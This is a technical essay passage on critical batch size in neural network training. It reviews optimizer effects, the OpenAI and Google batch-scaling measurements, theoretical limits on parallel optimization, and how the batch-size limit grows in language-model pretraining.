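Momentum and preconditioning both make the first term shrink faster and the second term larger. Zhang and colleagues showed that with a small batch and a low learning rate, momentum behaves like plain gradient descent with a learning rate of $\eta/(1-\beta)$. The speed and jitter are the same, so the firm could have raised the learning rate instead. With a large batch there is little jitter to enlarge, so the extra speed is a real gain. Preconditioning by $h^p$, for a power $p$ between 0 and 1, speeds up convergence by a factor of about $\kappa^p$ but also increases jitter.

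The optimizer also changes the critical batch size, which is the minimum data divided by the minimum steps. If momentum cuts the courier's minimum from 228 steps to 36 without changing the minimum data, the critical batch size rises about sixfold. There is a limit to how much data an optimizer can save. Zhang and colleagues' standard model had 10,000 directions and a target loss of 0.01, and by their statistical bound no optimizer could reach that target with fewer than 500,000 examples.

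The model is very simple, but it predicted what happened in real networks. Zhang and colleagues trained five networks on three image tasks and one language task, tuning the learning rate and other settings separately for each optimizer and batch size. Momentum took as many steps as plain gradient descent at small batches, but it kept scaling to larger ones. K-FAC, an optimizer that estimates curvature layer by layer, had the largest critical batch size in every case. K-FAC's advantage over Adam, and Adam's over momentum, was clearest in a small language model. Preconditioning sometimes saved steps even at the smallest batches. The differences between optimizers on one of the larger image networks became much smaller when the researchers measured progress on the training images instead of new ones.

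In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, the full study behind Google's blog post, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2019) had already found that momentum can use much larger batches than plain gradient descent. Lee, Torr and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training*, found the same on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They also derived the form of the trade-off curve for a general loss, not just a bowl-shaped one. In their formula, the minimum number of steps is inversely proportional to the best learning rate, which in their analysis can be at most about one divided by the fastest rate at which the gradient changes. They treat a worst-case guarantee as exact, so the derivation explains the form of the curve better than it predicts the numbers.

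Lee and colleagues tested this by deleting up to 90% of a network's connections before training. This made the gradient change faster, about three times faster on the digit network, and training took two to four times as many steps at every batch size. The critical batch size didn't fall, and with momentum it rose from about 512 images to about 2,048. So a task can need many more steps and still support at least as many copies per step.

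### Do newer optimizers use larger batches in language models?

Most language models have been trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Three newer optimizers, Muon, Shampoo and SOAP, use the fact that a network's weights are arranged in tables. Muon rescales the momentum for a whole table so that every independent direction in it has about the same size, which keeps a few steep directions from dominating the step. Shampoo and SOAP use past gradients to estimate how the rows and columns vary together, and precondition the step with that estimate. If the noisy quadratic model is a good guide, all three should tolerate larger batches than AdamW.

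In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP*, Yu, Heo and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW and Muon on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights. They kept the total number of training tokens the same, so a batch four times larger meant a quarter as many steps, and they retuned the learning rate at each batch size. The table shows the final loss (lower is better).

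| Batch size | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million tokens | 3.370 | 3.313 |
| 1 million tokens | 3.465 | 3.323 |
| 2 million tokens | 3.956 | 3.384 |

Between the smallest batch and the largest, AdamW's loss rose by 0.59 and Muon's by only 0.07. However, the results at 1 and 2 million tokens come from single runs, and a full comparison would require retuning more than the learning rate.

The AI company Essential AI ran a larger comparison in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025). It trained models with 500 million weights at 13 batch sizes from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, and further models with up to 4 billion weights. At each batch size, AdamW needed more tokens than Muon to reach the same loss, and the ratio of AdamW's token count to Muon's did not shrink as the batch grew.

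At a given batch size, the ratio of tokens is also the ratio of steps. If this ratio is the same at every batch size, Muon has cut the minimum data and the minimum steps by the same factor, and the critical batch size is unchanged. The critical batch size rises only if the ratio grows with batch size. Essential AI found that it generally grew for easy target losses and was at least level for harder ones. Muon therefore clearly saved steps, but the evidence that it raised the critical batch size is strongest for early in training. The tuning was reasonable but not exhaustive. The team searched finely on a model with 100 million weights, ran a smaller search across batch sizes at 1 billion, and used the resulting settings for the larger models.

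Sato, Naganuma and Iiduka (2025), in *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer*, got a less favourable result on a language model with 320 million weights. Muon needed fewer steps than AdamW, but its data savings shrank at the largest batches. They also found that higher momentum lowered Muon's critical batch size, the reverse of what happens with plain gradient descent. This is probably because Muon fixes the length of its update however large the momentum grows, so momentum can't lengthen the steps and mostly averages over recent batches, which has the same effect as a larger batch.

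Sato and colleagues' learning rates may account for part of the narrowing. They scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size and didn't test whether that was the best choice. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) tried 216 scaling rules for Muon on a small language model. At batch sizes of 1 million tokens or more, the square-root rule did worse than leaving the settings unchanged.

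At the largest scale, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA trained models with up to 72 billion weights at batch sizes of up to 100 million tokens. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* reports that Muon and SOAP stayed stable at these sizes while AdamW got worse. In one comparison, on a model with 30 billion weights, Muon used batches of 75 million tokens and AdamW used 25 million, so Muon took about a third as many steps over the same 3 trillion tokens. The resulting quality was about the same, with Muon scoring 61.9 on coding tests against AdamW's 62.2, and 81.5 on mathematics against 79.7.

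The NVIDIA team chose learning rates so that every optimizer changed the weights by a similar amount per step, instead of tuning each optimizer separately. They grew the batch gradually at the start only in the large-batch runs. The models were mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of weights. With 6 of 128 blocks active, a batch of 25 million tokens gives each block only about 1.2 million. The weights that all tokens share reach their limit first, and the figure of 100 million tokens doesn't apply to a network without such blocks.

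The most carefully tuned comparison suggests that the best optimizer for large batches depends on the batch size. Dang and colleagues tuned Adam, Muon, SOAP, Shampoo and Lion from scratch at each batch size they compared, from 128,000 to 2 million tokens, and every run used about 1.7 billion tokens in total. SOAP had the lowest loss up to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million it came third and Shampoo came first. The gap between SOAP and Shampoo at 2 million was only 0.021, far smaller than the AdamW penalty in the GPT-2 test, but careful tuning at a single smaller batch size would have suggested the opposite ranking. Earlier work, which used a different model and a different version of SOAP, found that SOAP's advantage over Shampoo grew over a similar range of batch sizes.

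Dang and colleagues also investigated where the extra loss from large batches comes from. Partway through training, they raised the batch from 128,000 to 2 million tokens but kept small-batch updates in the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions. When they switched in roughly the first three-quarters of the run, this removed 35% to 59.5% of the extra loss over the next 8% of training. Keeping small-batch updates in 768 random directions removed 3% at most. A small number of steep directions therefore causes much of the extra loss, as in the courier bowl, where the town weight limits the learning rate for everything else. The effect disappeared for switches near the end of training, when the learning rate was already falling.

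Together, these experiments make it likely that the newer optimizers can train language models with batches a few times larger than AdamW can use. None of them shows a gain of a hundredfold or more, which a million copies would need for every copy to be useful in a single batch.

### What theory guarantees about parallel learning

Mathematicians have asked how far parallel work can replace sequential steps in convex optimization, which deals with bowl-shaped losses that have no false bottoms. Shallue and colleagues quote two guarantees that mark the extremes. Suppose the slope of the loss never exceeds $M$. After $T$ steps, whatever the batch size, the remaining excess loss is at most a constant times

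$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{T}}$$

The batch size doesn't appear, so the guarantee offers no benefit from a larger batch. If the slope also changes gradually, at a rate of at most $h_{\max}$, and the optimizer uses a form of momentum, the limit becomes a constant times

$$\frac{h_{\max}}{T^2}+\frac{M}{\sqrt{TB}}$$

While the second term is larger, a batch $B$ times bigger needs $B$ times fewer steps. Once the batch is big enough, the first term becomes the larger one, and increasing the batch size does not reduce it. Setting each term equal to a target loss $\varepsilon$ shows that the minimum number of steps grows as $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and the batch size beyond which larger batches help little grows as $1/\varepsilon^{1.5}$. A target loss 100 times lower therefore raises the minimum number of steps about 10 times and the largest useful batch size about 1,000 times.

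Both formulas give upper limits on the loss, so training could go faster than these limits imply. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm can do better than a certain limit on some problem. Arkadi Nemirovski proved one for parallel optimization in 1994. Eric Balkanski and Yaron Singer published more in 2018, as did Blake Woodworth and colleagues. These results show that some losses still take many rounds to minimize, even with an enormous number of simultaneous gradient measurements per round.

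The idea behind such proofs is to hide each piece of information behind the previous one. Suppose the loss is the largest of several quantities,

$$L(w)=\max\left(v_1\!\cdot w,\;\; v_2\!\cdot w-\delta,\;\; v_3\!\cdot w-2\delta,\;\dots\right)$$

where $v_1, v_2, v_3$ and so on are directions that nobody knows in advance, and $\delta$ is a small gap. When all the weights are zero, the first quantity is the largest, so the gradient is $v_1$ and contains nothing about $v_2$. Only after the weights have moved far enough against $v_1$ does the second quantity become the largest and $v_2$ appear in the gradient. To reach the bottom, the weights have to move against all the directions.

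Testing a million different settings of the weights in one round would not let the copies skip ahead. A guess reveals $v_2$ only if it leans noticeably towards it, and in a space with a million dimensions almost no guess does. The chance that a guess of length 1 leans even 1% towards a random direction is below one in $10^{21}$. A million copies would all get $v_1$ back, and a trillion almost certainly would too. Each round reveals about one new direction, so finding 1,000 hidden directions takes about 1,000 rounds.

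Nobody designs a neural network's loss to hide information in this way, and the loss isn't convex either, so the lower bounds don't give an estimate of how many steps a language model needs. Shallue and colleagues make a similar point about the upper bounds, which rest on assumptions that neural networks violate. Only experiments can show whether those bounds describe real training. The lower bounds do rule out a general argument that enough copies can always replace sequential steps. Anyone who expects a million copies to finish training in a handful of steps needs a reason specific to the task.

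The courier bowl and the hidden directions also need many steps for different reasons. In the bowl, the first batch already contains the village time, so a better optimizer can extract it at once. No optimizer can do this with the hidden directions, because the information isn't in the batch until the weights have moved. Muon's savings suggest that at least part of the minimum for language models is of the first kind, which a better optimizer can reduce. Some learning from experience is clearly of the second kind. If a job has two stages and no copy can yet complete the first, even a million attempts contain no information about the second, so the copies have to get better at the first stage before they can learn the second.

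## Batch-size limits measured across tasks

McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI and Shallue and colleagues at Google measured the batch-size limit across many tasks at about the same time. Their measurements roughly agree where they tested similar tasks, but the two groups disagree about why the limit is a few hundred examples for some tasks and millions for others. The explanation matters for AI copies learning together, because if harder tasks have higher limits, the tasks that need the most experience are also the ones where the most copies can help.

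### OpenAI's measurements

McCandlish and colleagues trained networks on each task with many combinations of batch size and learning rate. They set a series of targets, such as error rates from 20% down to 0.4% for recognizing house numbers. For each target and batch size, they took the run that reached the target fastest and recorded how many steps and examples it used. They fitted the trade-off curve to these points to get the minimum steps and the minimum data, and from those the critical batch size.

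The tasks ranged from recognizing handwritten digits to playing Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players fight for about 45 minutes to destroy each other's base. The table gives each task's critical batch size, averaged over training, and its average simple noise scale from a single run.

| Task | Unit | Critical batch size | Simple noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | images | 200 | 900 |
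| House numbers (SVHN) | images | 500 | 4,000 |
| Small photographs, 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | images | 900 | 2,000 |
| Photographs, 1,000 categories (ImageNet) | images | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Compressing and redrawing house numbers (autoencoder) | images | 40 | 2 |
| Predicting news text (Billion Word) | tokens | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Seven Atari games | frames | 400 to 8,000 | 1,000 to 20,000 |
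| Dota 2, one against one | frames | 3 million | 300,000 |
| Dota 2, five against five | frames | above 8 million (estimate) | 24 million |

The units differ between tasks, so a larger critical batch size doesn't always allow more copies. In the Atari experiments, each copy of the game contributed five frames per step, and the team changed the batch size by changing the number of copies. A critical batch size of 400 to 8,000 frames therefore means 80 to 1,600 copies. The language model read passages of 20 tokens, so 100,000 tokens is 5,000 passages. Its limit depended mainly on the total number of tokens and hardly at all on how they were split into passages.

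The averages also don't show how much the limit grew during training. At the start of training, the critical batch size was about 700 tokens for the language model and 50,000 frames for one-on-one Dota.

The figure for five-a-side Dota is weaker than the others because McCandlish and colleagues couldn't afford the runs needed to measure it. Instead, they treated the batch size already chosen by the team training the agent, 8 million frames, as a lower bound. But that choice doesn't show that the critical size is larger, since a team can use a batch well above the critical size and waste data. The measured noise scale of 24 million frames is better evidence.

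### How well the noise scale predicted the limit

McCandlish and colleagues claim only that the noise scale predicts the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude, and the table broadly supports this. Excluding Atari, where the figures are ranges, ranking the tasks by noise scale gives the same order as ranking them by critical batch size, except that house numbers and CIFAR-10 are swapped. A prediction this rough is useful because the critical batch size varies by a factor of more than 100,000 across tasks.

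For a single task, however, the errors are large and go in both directions. The noise scale was eight times too high for house numbers and ten times too low for one-on-one Dota. It was 20 times too low for the autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and redraw it. McCandlish and colleagues write that they cannot explain which tasks come out too high and which too low. Uneven curvature probably contributes, since the full noise scale, which accounts for curvature, came closer to the measured limit for house numbers.

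These errors would lead labs to use far more data or training steps than necessary. According to the trade-off curve, a lab that trained on house numbers with a batch of 4,000 images, as the noise scale suggests, would use nine times the minimum data. A lab that trained the one-on-one Dota agent with 300,000 frames per step would take 11 times the minimum number of steps. It might conclude that more copies wouldn't help, although ten times as many would cut the steps by more than 80%.

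### Google's 168,160 training runs

Shallue and colleagues at Google trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of a data set, a network and an optimizer. The data sets covered image classification and text prediction, and the optimizers were plain gradient descent and two forms of momentum. The team counted the steps a network needed to reach a fixed error on data it had not trained on, whereas OpenAI's team mostly measured progress on the training data.

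The researchers tuned the learning rate, momentum and any schedule for lowering the learning rate separately for each batch size, usually with 100 training runs each. If the best setting lay near the edge of the range they had searched, they searched again over a new range. Earlier researchers had often tuned at one batch size and used a formula to choose the settings for the others.

The researchers call the range in which doubling the batch halves the number of steps "perfect scaling". The upper limit of this range varied across tasks from 16 to 8,192 examples. The largest batch that still saved any steps varied from about 512 to 65,536 examples. In text workloads, an example is a sentence.

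For ResNet-8, a small image network, the batch-size limit on CIFAR-10 depended on the optimizer. Perfect scaling ended at 16 images with plain gradient descent but lasted to 256 with momentum. Even with momentum, Shallue and Dahl report that batches above 1,024 images saved no further training steps. They found that ResNet-50, a much deeper network trained on ImageNet, was still saving steps at 65,536 images.

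The ResNet-8 speedup also levels off more abruptly than OpenAI's curve predicts. On that curve, going from 10% extra data to 10% extra steps takes a 100-fold increase in batch size. For ResNet-8 with momentum, going all the way from perfect scaling to no benefit took a four-fold increase. The exact factor depends on how small a departure from perfect scaling or from no benefit counts, but the result suggests that some tasks reach their limit more abruptly than the theory implies.

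Shallue and colleagues describe some weaknesses in their protocol. They measured the error more often when training with small batches, which gave those networks more chances to hit the target by luck. When a first search failed, they more often ran a second one for large batches. These biases favour opposite ends of the range, so they probably don't explain the overall pattern. The researchers also chose the search ranges by hand, and they were less confident in the results for networks that needed a learning-rate schedule.

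### Why large batches had seemed to harm quality

Shallue and colleagues found that many reports of large batches making networks do worse on new data were due to the way researchers had set up the comparisons. If the effect were real, a large collective would learn quickly but handle new data less well.

Experiments commonly gave every batch size the same amount of data. Dominic Masters and Carlo Luschi did this in 2018 with ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy fell once batches exceeded 16 images. They used plain gradient descent, for which Google's team confirmed that perfect scaling ends at a batch size of 16. Beyond that, doubling the batch no longer halves the number of steps needed, so a network given half the steps ends up undertrained. The large-batch networks could have matched the small-batch result with more data or with momentum.

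Tuning caused similar problems. Finding the best learning rate for a small batch and then scaling it by a formula favors batch sizes close to the one used for tuning. Google's team found that no simple formula held across all their workloads, and that the best learning rate sometimes fell as the batch grew. Some earlier experiments also used batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network using averages over the batch. When those averages cover the whole batch, changing the batch size changes what the network is learning to do.

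Large batches still had one real effect, which was to remove noise that can help stop a network from memorizing its training examples. Within the team's training budget, ResNet-50 couldn't reach the target error of 25% on ImageNet with batches above 16,384 images until the team added label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less certain of the right answer. Label smoothing lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and made no apparent difference at small ones. The team had already tried two other remedies without success. So a large group of AI copies need not learn worse, but its developers may have to find a replacement for the noise.

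### Does a harder task have a higher limit?

OpenAI concluded from its measurements that subjectively harder tasks can use larger batches. In image recognition, the limit rises from handwritten digits to house numbers to ImageNet. In games, it rises by a factor of more than 10,000 from Pong, one of the simplest Atari games, to five-a-side Dota. The proposed reason is that examples from a complex task have less in common, so each one adds something that the others don't. McCandlish and colleagues also expected higher limits for tasks with rare rewards or long delays before the outcome. On this view, future models doing harder work should be able to learn from the shared experience of more copies.

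Shallue and colleagues at Google changed the data set while keeping the network and optimizer the same, and found only small differences. ResNet-50 scaled almost identically on ImageNet and on Open Images, a larger photo collection in which each picture can have several labels. The limit was slightly lower on a text collection about 1,000 times larger than Billion Word. Changing the network made more difference. On the same news text, a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, could use much larger batches than an LSTM, the older design that OpenAI had tested. Shallue and colleagues concluded that no obvious property of a task predicts its limit.

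The measurements are fairly consistent, and the disagreement is mostly about causes. OpenAI's critical batch size for CIFAR-10 is 900 images, which is within the range of 256 to 1,024 over which ResNet-8 went from perfect scaling to no benefit. For ImageNet, a critical batch size of 15,000 images implies that doubling the batch from 32,768 to 65,536 saves about 16% of the steps, which is consistent with Google's finding that ResNet-50 was still benefiting from larger batches.

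Each study also left out what the other one varied. Google's comparisons between data sets covered a narrow range of difficulty, pairing handwritten digits with pictures of clothing, ImageNet with Open Images, and one collection of text with another. The researchers never trained the same network on both digits and ImageNet, and they included no games. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that a much larger change in difficulty could have a large effect. The clothing pictures, which are somewhat harder to classify than digits, did allow slightly larger batches.

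OpenAI's team changed the network and often the optimizer along with the task. They trained the digit network with plain gradient descent, the ImageNet network with momentum, and the Atari and Dota agents with different learning algorithms. The batch-size limit rose 75-fold from digits to ImageNet, but only some of that rise can safely be attributed to the images. For ResNet-8, momentum alone changed the batch size at which perfect scaling ended by a factor of 16.

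Closer comparisons within OpenAI's results still point in the direction OpenAI claims. The critical batch size rose from 200 images for the digit network to 500 for the house-number network, which had the same design and apparently the same optimizer. It rose from 900 for the CIFAR-10 network to 15,000 for the ImageNet network. Those two belonged to the same family and both used momentum, but the ImageNet network was deeper, so the comparison isn't a clean test.

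Task difficulty may not be what sets the limit. OpenAI's autoencoder and classifier used the same house-number photographs, but the critical batch size was 40 images for the autoencoder and 500 for the classifier. Redrawing a photograph isn't obviously easier than reading the number in it. McCandlish and colleagues had predicted the difference, reasoning that a network that must reproduce a whole image gets more information from each example than one that learns only from a label.

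Google researchers trained models on a random half of ImageNet's images and, separately, on a subset of about the same size that contained only half the categories. The half-category subset scaled about as well as the full data set, while the random half stopped scaling perfectly at a smaller batch size. The differences were small, but they don't fit a simple rule that easier tasks have lower batch-size limits, since choosing among 500 categories should be easier than choosing among 1,000.

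The two accounts are compatible if gradient noise largely sets the limit, as the theory implies. Harder tasks often have more varied data, which would explain OpenAI's trend. The network also affects the gradients, which would explain some of what Google found. OpenAI's post claims that the noise scale appears to explain a major portion of the variation in Google's results, but gives no calculation. The simple noise scale can't explain all of it, because it leaves out the optimizer, which also changes the limit. A company can therefore expect more varied work to support more copies, but it would still have to measure how many.

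### The comparison between Dota and Atari

Higher limits help only if harder tasks don't also need far more training steps. McCandlish and colleagues report that the noise scale for Dota was roughly 1,000 times that for Atari, but the number of training steps did not grow by as much. They suggest that "perhaps" much of the extra computing needed for more powerful models can therefore run in parallel.

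Their paper gives no step counts for the comparison and cites an early report on the Dota agent, OpenAI Five. In that report, OpenAI (2018) says the agent played 180 years of games against itself every day, equivalent to about 66,000 games running at once at normal speed. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the finished agent, which beat the world champions in 2019. It trained for 180 days on a batch of about 2 million frames every two seconds, or about 7.8 million steps. That total includes steps taken while adapting to changes in the game and in the agent's design. A second agent, trained from scratch on the final setup, surpassed the first in two months, or about 2.6 million steps at the same pace.

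Whether that is "not so much larger" depends on the Atari figure. If an Atari agent needs 100,000 steps, the second Dota agent took 26 times as many. With batches 1,000 times larger, it would have used 26,000 times as much data, and most of that increase would have come from the batch size. Even if Atari needs only 10,000 steps, the ratio of steps is 260, still well below 1,000. So the inference holds even if the step count is fairly far off, provided the noise scale is a good guide to the useful batch size. It may not be, since it was ten times too low for one-on-one Dota. When the team later tested larger batches on the five-a-side game early in training, the speed-up was less than proportional.

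The comparison also depends on choices that made Dota easier to learn. The agent earned rewards for gold, kills and other signs of progress as well as for winning. In an earlier experiment on the one-on-one game, an agent rewarded only for winning or losing trained about ten times more slowly, and it ended up less skilled than OpenAI's best one-on-one agent. The final agent played with 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts chose which items to buy. A harder version of the task, with less frequent feedback, might have needed many more steps whatever the batch size.

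The Dota result is good evidence that training on one very complex task could use far more parallel experience than training on simple games can. It is weak evidence that the number of steps generally grows slowly with difficulty, because the comparison covers only two kinds of game, with different networks, learning algorithms and standards of success. A stronger test would train the same network with the same optimizer on increasingly difficult tasks and measure the minimum number of steps for each.

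## How the limit grows in language-model pretraining

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a large collection of text. This comes closer than games or image tasks to showing how the limit changes as a task gets harder, because researchers can train the same kind of network with the same optimizer on more and more text, to a lower and lower loss, and measure how the useful batch size changes. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss falls predictably as model size, data and compute increase. They also used the trade-off curve to relate the loss to the number of training steps.

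### Data matters more than model size

Labs usually increase model size and data together, which makes it hard to tell which one raises the limit. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* They used Adam to train models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights on C4, a collection of web text. Their batches ranged from 64 to 16,384 sequences of 512 tokens each, or about 33,000 to 8.4 million tokens.

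For each model, they first trained with a batch of 256 sequences on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for dividing a computing budget between model and data. The final loss of that run became the target for every other batch size. They also used the run to calculate how many steps other batch sizes would need under perfect scaling, where doubling the batch halves the steps. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch that reaches the target in at most 20% more steps than perfect scaling would require. For example, if a batch of 256 takes 100,000 steps, a batch of 2,560 would take 10,000 under perfect scaling, so it is within the limit if it takes no more than 12,000.

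Labs normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so they have to decide in advance when training will end. Here a run ended only when it reached the target, so the researchers kept the learning rate constant and measured the loss on a running average of the weights, which smooths out much of the jitter late in training. This worked about as well as the usual schedules, especially for large batches. They couldn't tune every setting for every model, so they chose the learning rate and momentum mostly on a model with 151 million weights and retuned two other settings for each model and batch size.

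The last two columns of the results table come from applying the original definition of the critical batch size to the curve the researchers fitted to each model's step counts.

| Weights | Training tokens | Critical batch, 20% rule | Critical batch, original definition | Minimum steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 0.38 million tokens | 1.1 million tokens | 1,300 |
| 151 million | 3.1 billion | 0.49 million tokens | 1.7 million tokens | 1,750 |
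| 302 million | 6.1 billion | 0.71 million tokens | 2.8 million tokens | 2,100 |
| 604 million | 12.3 billion | 0.97 million tokens | 4.0 million tokens | 2,460 |
| 1.2 billion | 24.6 billion | 1.3 million tokens | 5.7 million tokens | 3,900 |

From the first row to the last, the data grew 14-fold, the limit under the 20% rule grew 3.4-fold, and the minimum number of steps tripled.

Two further experiments varied model size and data size separately. In the first, the researchers kept the data at 3.1 billion tokens and trained models from 151 million to 1.2 billion weights. The limit hardly changed, and their fit implies a model eight times larger has a limit only about 20% higher. In the second, they kept the model at 302 million weights and varied the data from about a quarter to four times the usual amount. The limit rose about as fast as it had when model and data grew together. Making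 the network deeper instead of wider made no difference to the limit.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theory to explain both findings. As a network gets wider, its training trajectory approaches a fixed limit, provided its designers scale the initial weights and learning rates suitably. Beyond a certain width, the curve of training steps against batch size therefore stops changing.

For the effect of data, they analysed linear regression, where the final error depends on the learning rate and the batch size only through their ratio. A high ratio learns faster but leaves more jitter, and the best ratio falls as the amount of data grows. A lab can lower the ratio by cutting the learning rate, which saves no steps, or by enlarging the batch, which does. So the more data there is, the larger the batch that still gives the best result. In the main case, the critical batch size grows as

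$$D^{\,1-a/b}$$

where $D$ is the amount of data, $a$ measures how quickly the curvature falls off from one direction to the next, and $b$ measures how quickly each direction's share of the starting error falls off. If $b$ is no larger than $a$, too much of the error lies in shallow directions, like the courier's village quote. The critical batch size is then a single example, however much data there is. The theory therefore allows the limit to grow with data but doesn't guarantee it, and the growth in language models is an experimental finding.

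### Ten times the data, three times the steps

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study of how to select training text, gives the fitted rule as

$$B^*=22.91\times D^{0.47}$$

with both the critical batch size $B^*$ and the training data $D$ in tokens. The original paper uses different units. Its text puts $D$ in billions of tokens, but its table of forecasts works only if $D$ is in millions and the batch is in sequences of 512 tokens. For 30 billion training tokens, the table forecasts 2,833 sequences, or about 1.5 million tokens, while the all-token version gives about 1.9 million.

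The exponent determines how fast the limit grows, while the units affect only its size. With ten times the data, the critical batch size grows by a factor of $10^{0.47}$, or about 3. The number of steps is the data divided by the batch size, so it grows by a factor of $10^{0.53}$, or about 3.4. A run that takes 100,000 steps at its critical batch size would take about 340,000 with ten times the data, compared with a million if the batch size stayed the same. With a thousand times the data, the critical batch size grows 26-fold and the number of steps 39-fold. Adding machines or copies can make training time grow more slowly than the data, but it still grows.

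Zhang and colleagues found that changing the 20% allowance to 10% or 50% moves the exponent only to 0.48 or 0.44. The range of the data is a bigger concern. The fit uses runs of up to about 25 billion tokens, while *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* puts typical production runs at more than 15 trillion, about 600 times as much.

### Measuring the limit partway through training

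Merrill and colleagues measured the limit in much longer runs without repeating them from the start. They used OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and the weights saved at many points during training. In their method, called branched training, they start several runs from one set of saved weights. Each branch uses a different batch size, with the learning rate set by the square-root rule, and trains on 2 billion more tokens. The critical batch size at that point in training is the largest batch size whose final loss is no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch size.

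For the model with 1 billion weights, the limit started near zero, reached about 2,048 documents after 168 billion tokens and about 4,096 after 503 billion, and then levelled off. The search covered batches of up to 8,192 documents, so the plateau isn't simply the edge of the range. Each document has 4,096 tokens, so the plateau is about 17 million tokens per step. If each copy contributed one document, 4,096 copies would fill the batch. The model with 7 billion weights behaved much the same, which supports the finding that model size has little effect.

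The researchers also estimated the gradient noise scale throughout training, using gradients from single documents and batches of 64. For both models, it was several orders of magnitude below the limit they had measured, and for the larger model it also followed a different pattern over time. A lab that set its batch size by the noise scale would have used a batch at least a hundred times too small, compared with errors of roughly tenfold in OpenAI's tests on smaller tasks.

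Late in training, branched training can't show whether a large batch is wasting data, because 2 billion tokens is too little text. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, reproduces a well-known formula for language models, as refit by Epoch AI. In it, the part of the loss that more data can remove is about $2{,}085/D^{0.366}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. By this formula, going from 300 to 302 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.0003, so a branch that learned nothing from its 2 billion tokens would still pass the 0.01 test. The method can detect batches that destabilize training or add jitter, but not ones that only learn slowly. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the 0.01 tolerance arbitrarily and that a longer test might give a larger limit.

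Their full-length runs are a better check. They trained the smaller model on 608 billion tokens, then on 50 billion more while lowering the learning rate to zero. One run kept a small batch throughout, one kept a large batch, and one used batch-size warmup, which starts with a small batch and doubles it whenever the measured limit allows.

| Run | Batch size in documents | Steps saved | Final loss |
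|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 1,024 | none | 2.5486 |
| Batch-size warmup | 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.5433 |
| Large batch | 4,096 | 75% | 2.5506 |

Batch-size warmup took 43% fewer steps than the small batch and ended with a slightly lower loss, but the small batch did slightly better on a set of question-answering tasks. Merrill and colleagues report one run of each kind, so differences this small could be due to chance.

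The large-batch run used 17 million tokens per step from the beginning, which for most of the run was above the limit measured by branching, and it saved 75% of the steps. Its final loss was 0.002 higher than the small-batch run's, a difference that about 6% more text would make up, by the formula above. The limit measured by branching may therefore have been too low, because much of the jitter from large batches fades when the learning rate falls at the end.

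### Does the limit keep growing?

At 600 billion training tokens, the fit from Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch size of about 8 million tokens, or about 6 million in the original paper's units. Merrill and colleagues found a plateau of 17 million. Some difference is expected because the branches in Merrill and colleagues' work measure the limit at one moment in training, while the fit describes a whole run, including the early part when the limit is low.

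The large-batch run suggests that the fit is too low at this scale. That run used 17 million tokens per step throughout and lost the equivalent of about 6% of its data, well within a 20% allowance. The fit was extrapolating to 24 times more data than its largest run used. Sequence length may also matter. Schaipp lists another published rule in which the best batch size, measured in tokens, is proportional to sequence length. If the critical batch size works the same way, Zhang and colleagues' forecast of about 12,000 sequences becomes 49 million tokens with OLMo's longer sequences. In OpenAI's early language experiment, however, the limit depended mainly on the total number of tokens.

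The disagreement matters more for larger runs. If the plateau is real, the limit for a whole run levels off at 17 million tokens, and from then on ten times the data needs ten times the steps. If the fit holds, the limit is about 28 to 36 million tokens for a run of 15 trillion tokens, and it triples with every further tenfold increase in data. The two predictions for the number of steps differ by a factor of about two at 15 trillion tokens and five or six at 150 trillion.

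Neither prediction has been tested well enough to rely on at that scale. The plateau comes from direct but imprecise measurements over hundreds of billions of tokens, and the fit comes from a careful experiment on much smaller runs. Merrill and colleagues expect the limit for a whole run to rise with data, because the early period makes up a shrinking share of the average, but they say it is unclear whether the pattern they saw would produce the growth that the fit predicts. Both sets of measurements used Adam or AdamW, and an optimizer such as Muon may allow larger batches.

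### When a batch is too small

In experiments with AdamW, one batch size gives the lowest loss for a given amount of text, and both smaller and larger batches do worse. This contradicts the original trade-off curve, on which the smallest batch always uses the least data, so a small collective would learn slowly but waste no data.

Schaipp builds this into a formula for the final loss:

$$L=L_0+\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{B^{\beta}}+\frac{c}{S^{\gamma}}$$

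Here $N$ is the number of weights, $B$ is the batch size in tokens, $S$ is the number of steps, and the other symbols are constants fitted to experiments. The $a$ and $b$ are unrelated to the exponents in the regression theory. As the batch size grows without limit, the third term vanishes but the fourth remains, so more data per step can't fully make up for too few steps. The third term remains however many steps are taken, so training with a tiny batch can't reach a low loss however long it runs.

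With a fixed amount of text, a larger batch means fewer steps, and the best batch size balances the two terms. Schaipp fitted the formula to 246 combinations of model size, batch size and data from a public collection of about 3,000 AdamW runs. The result was

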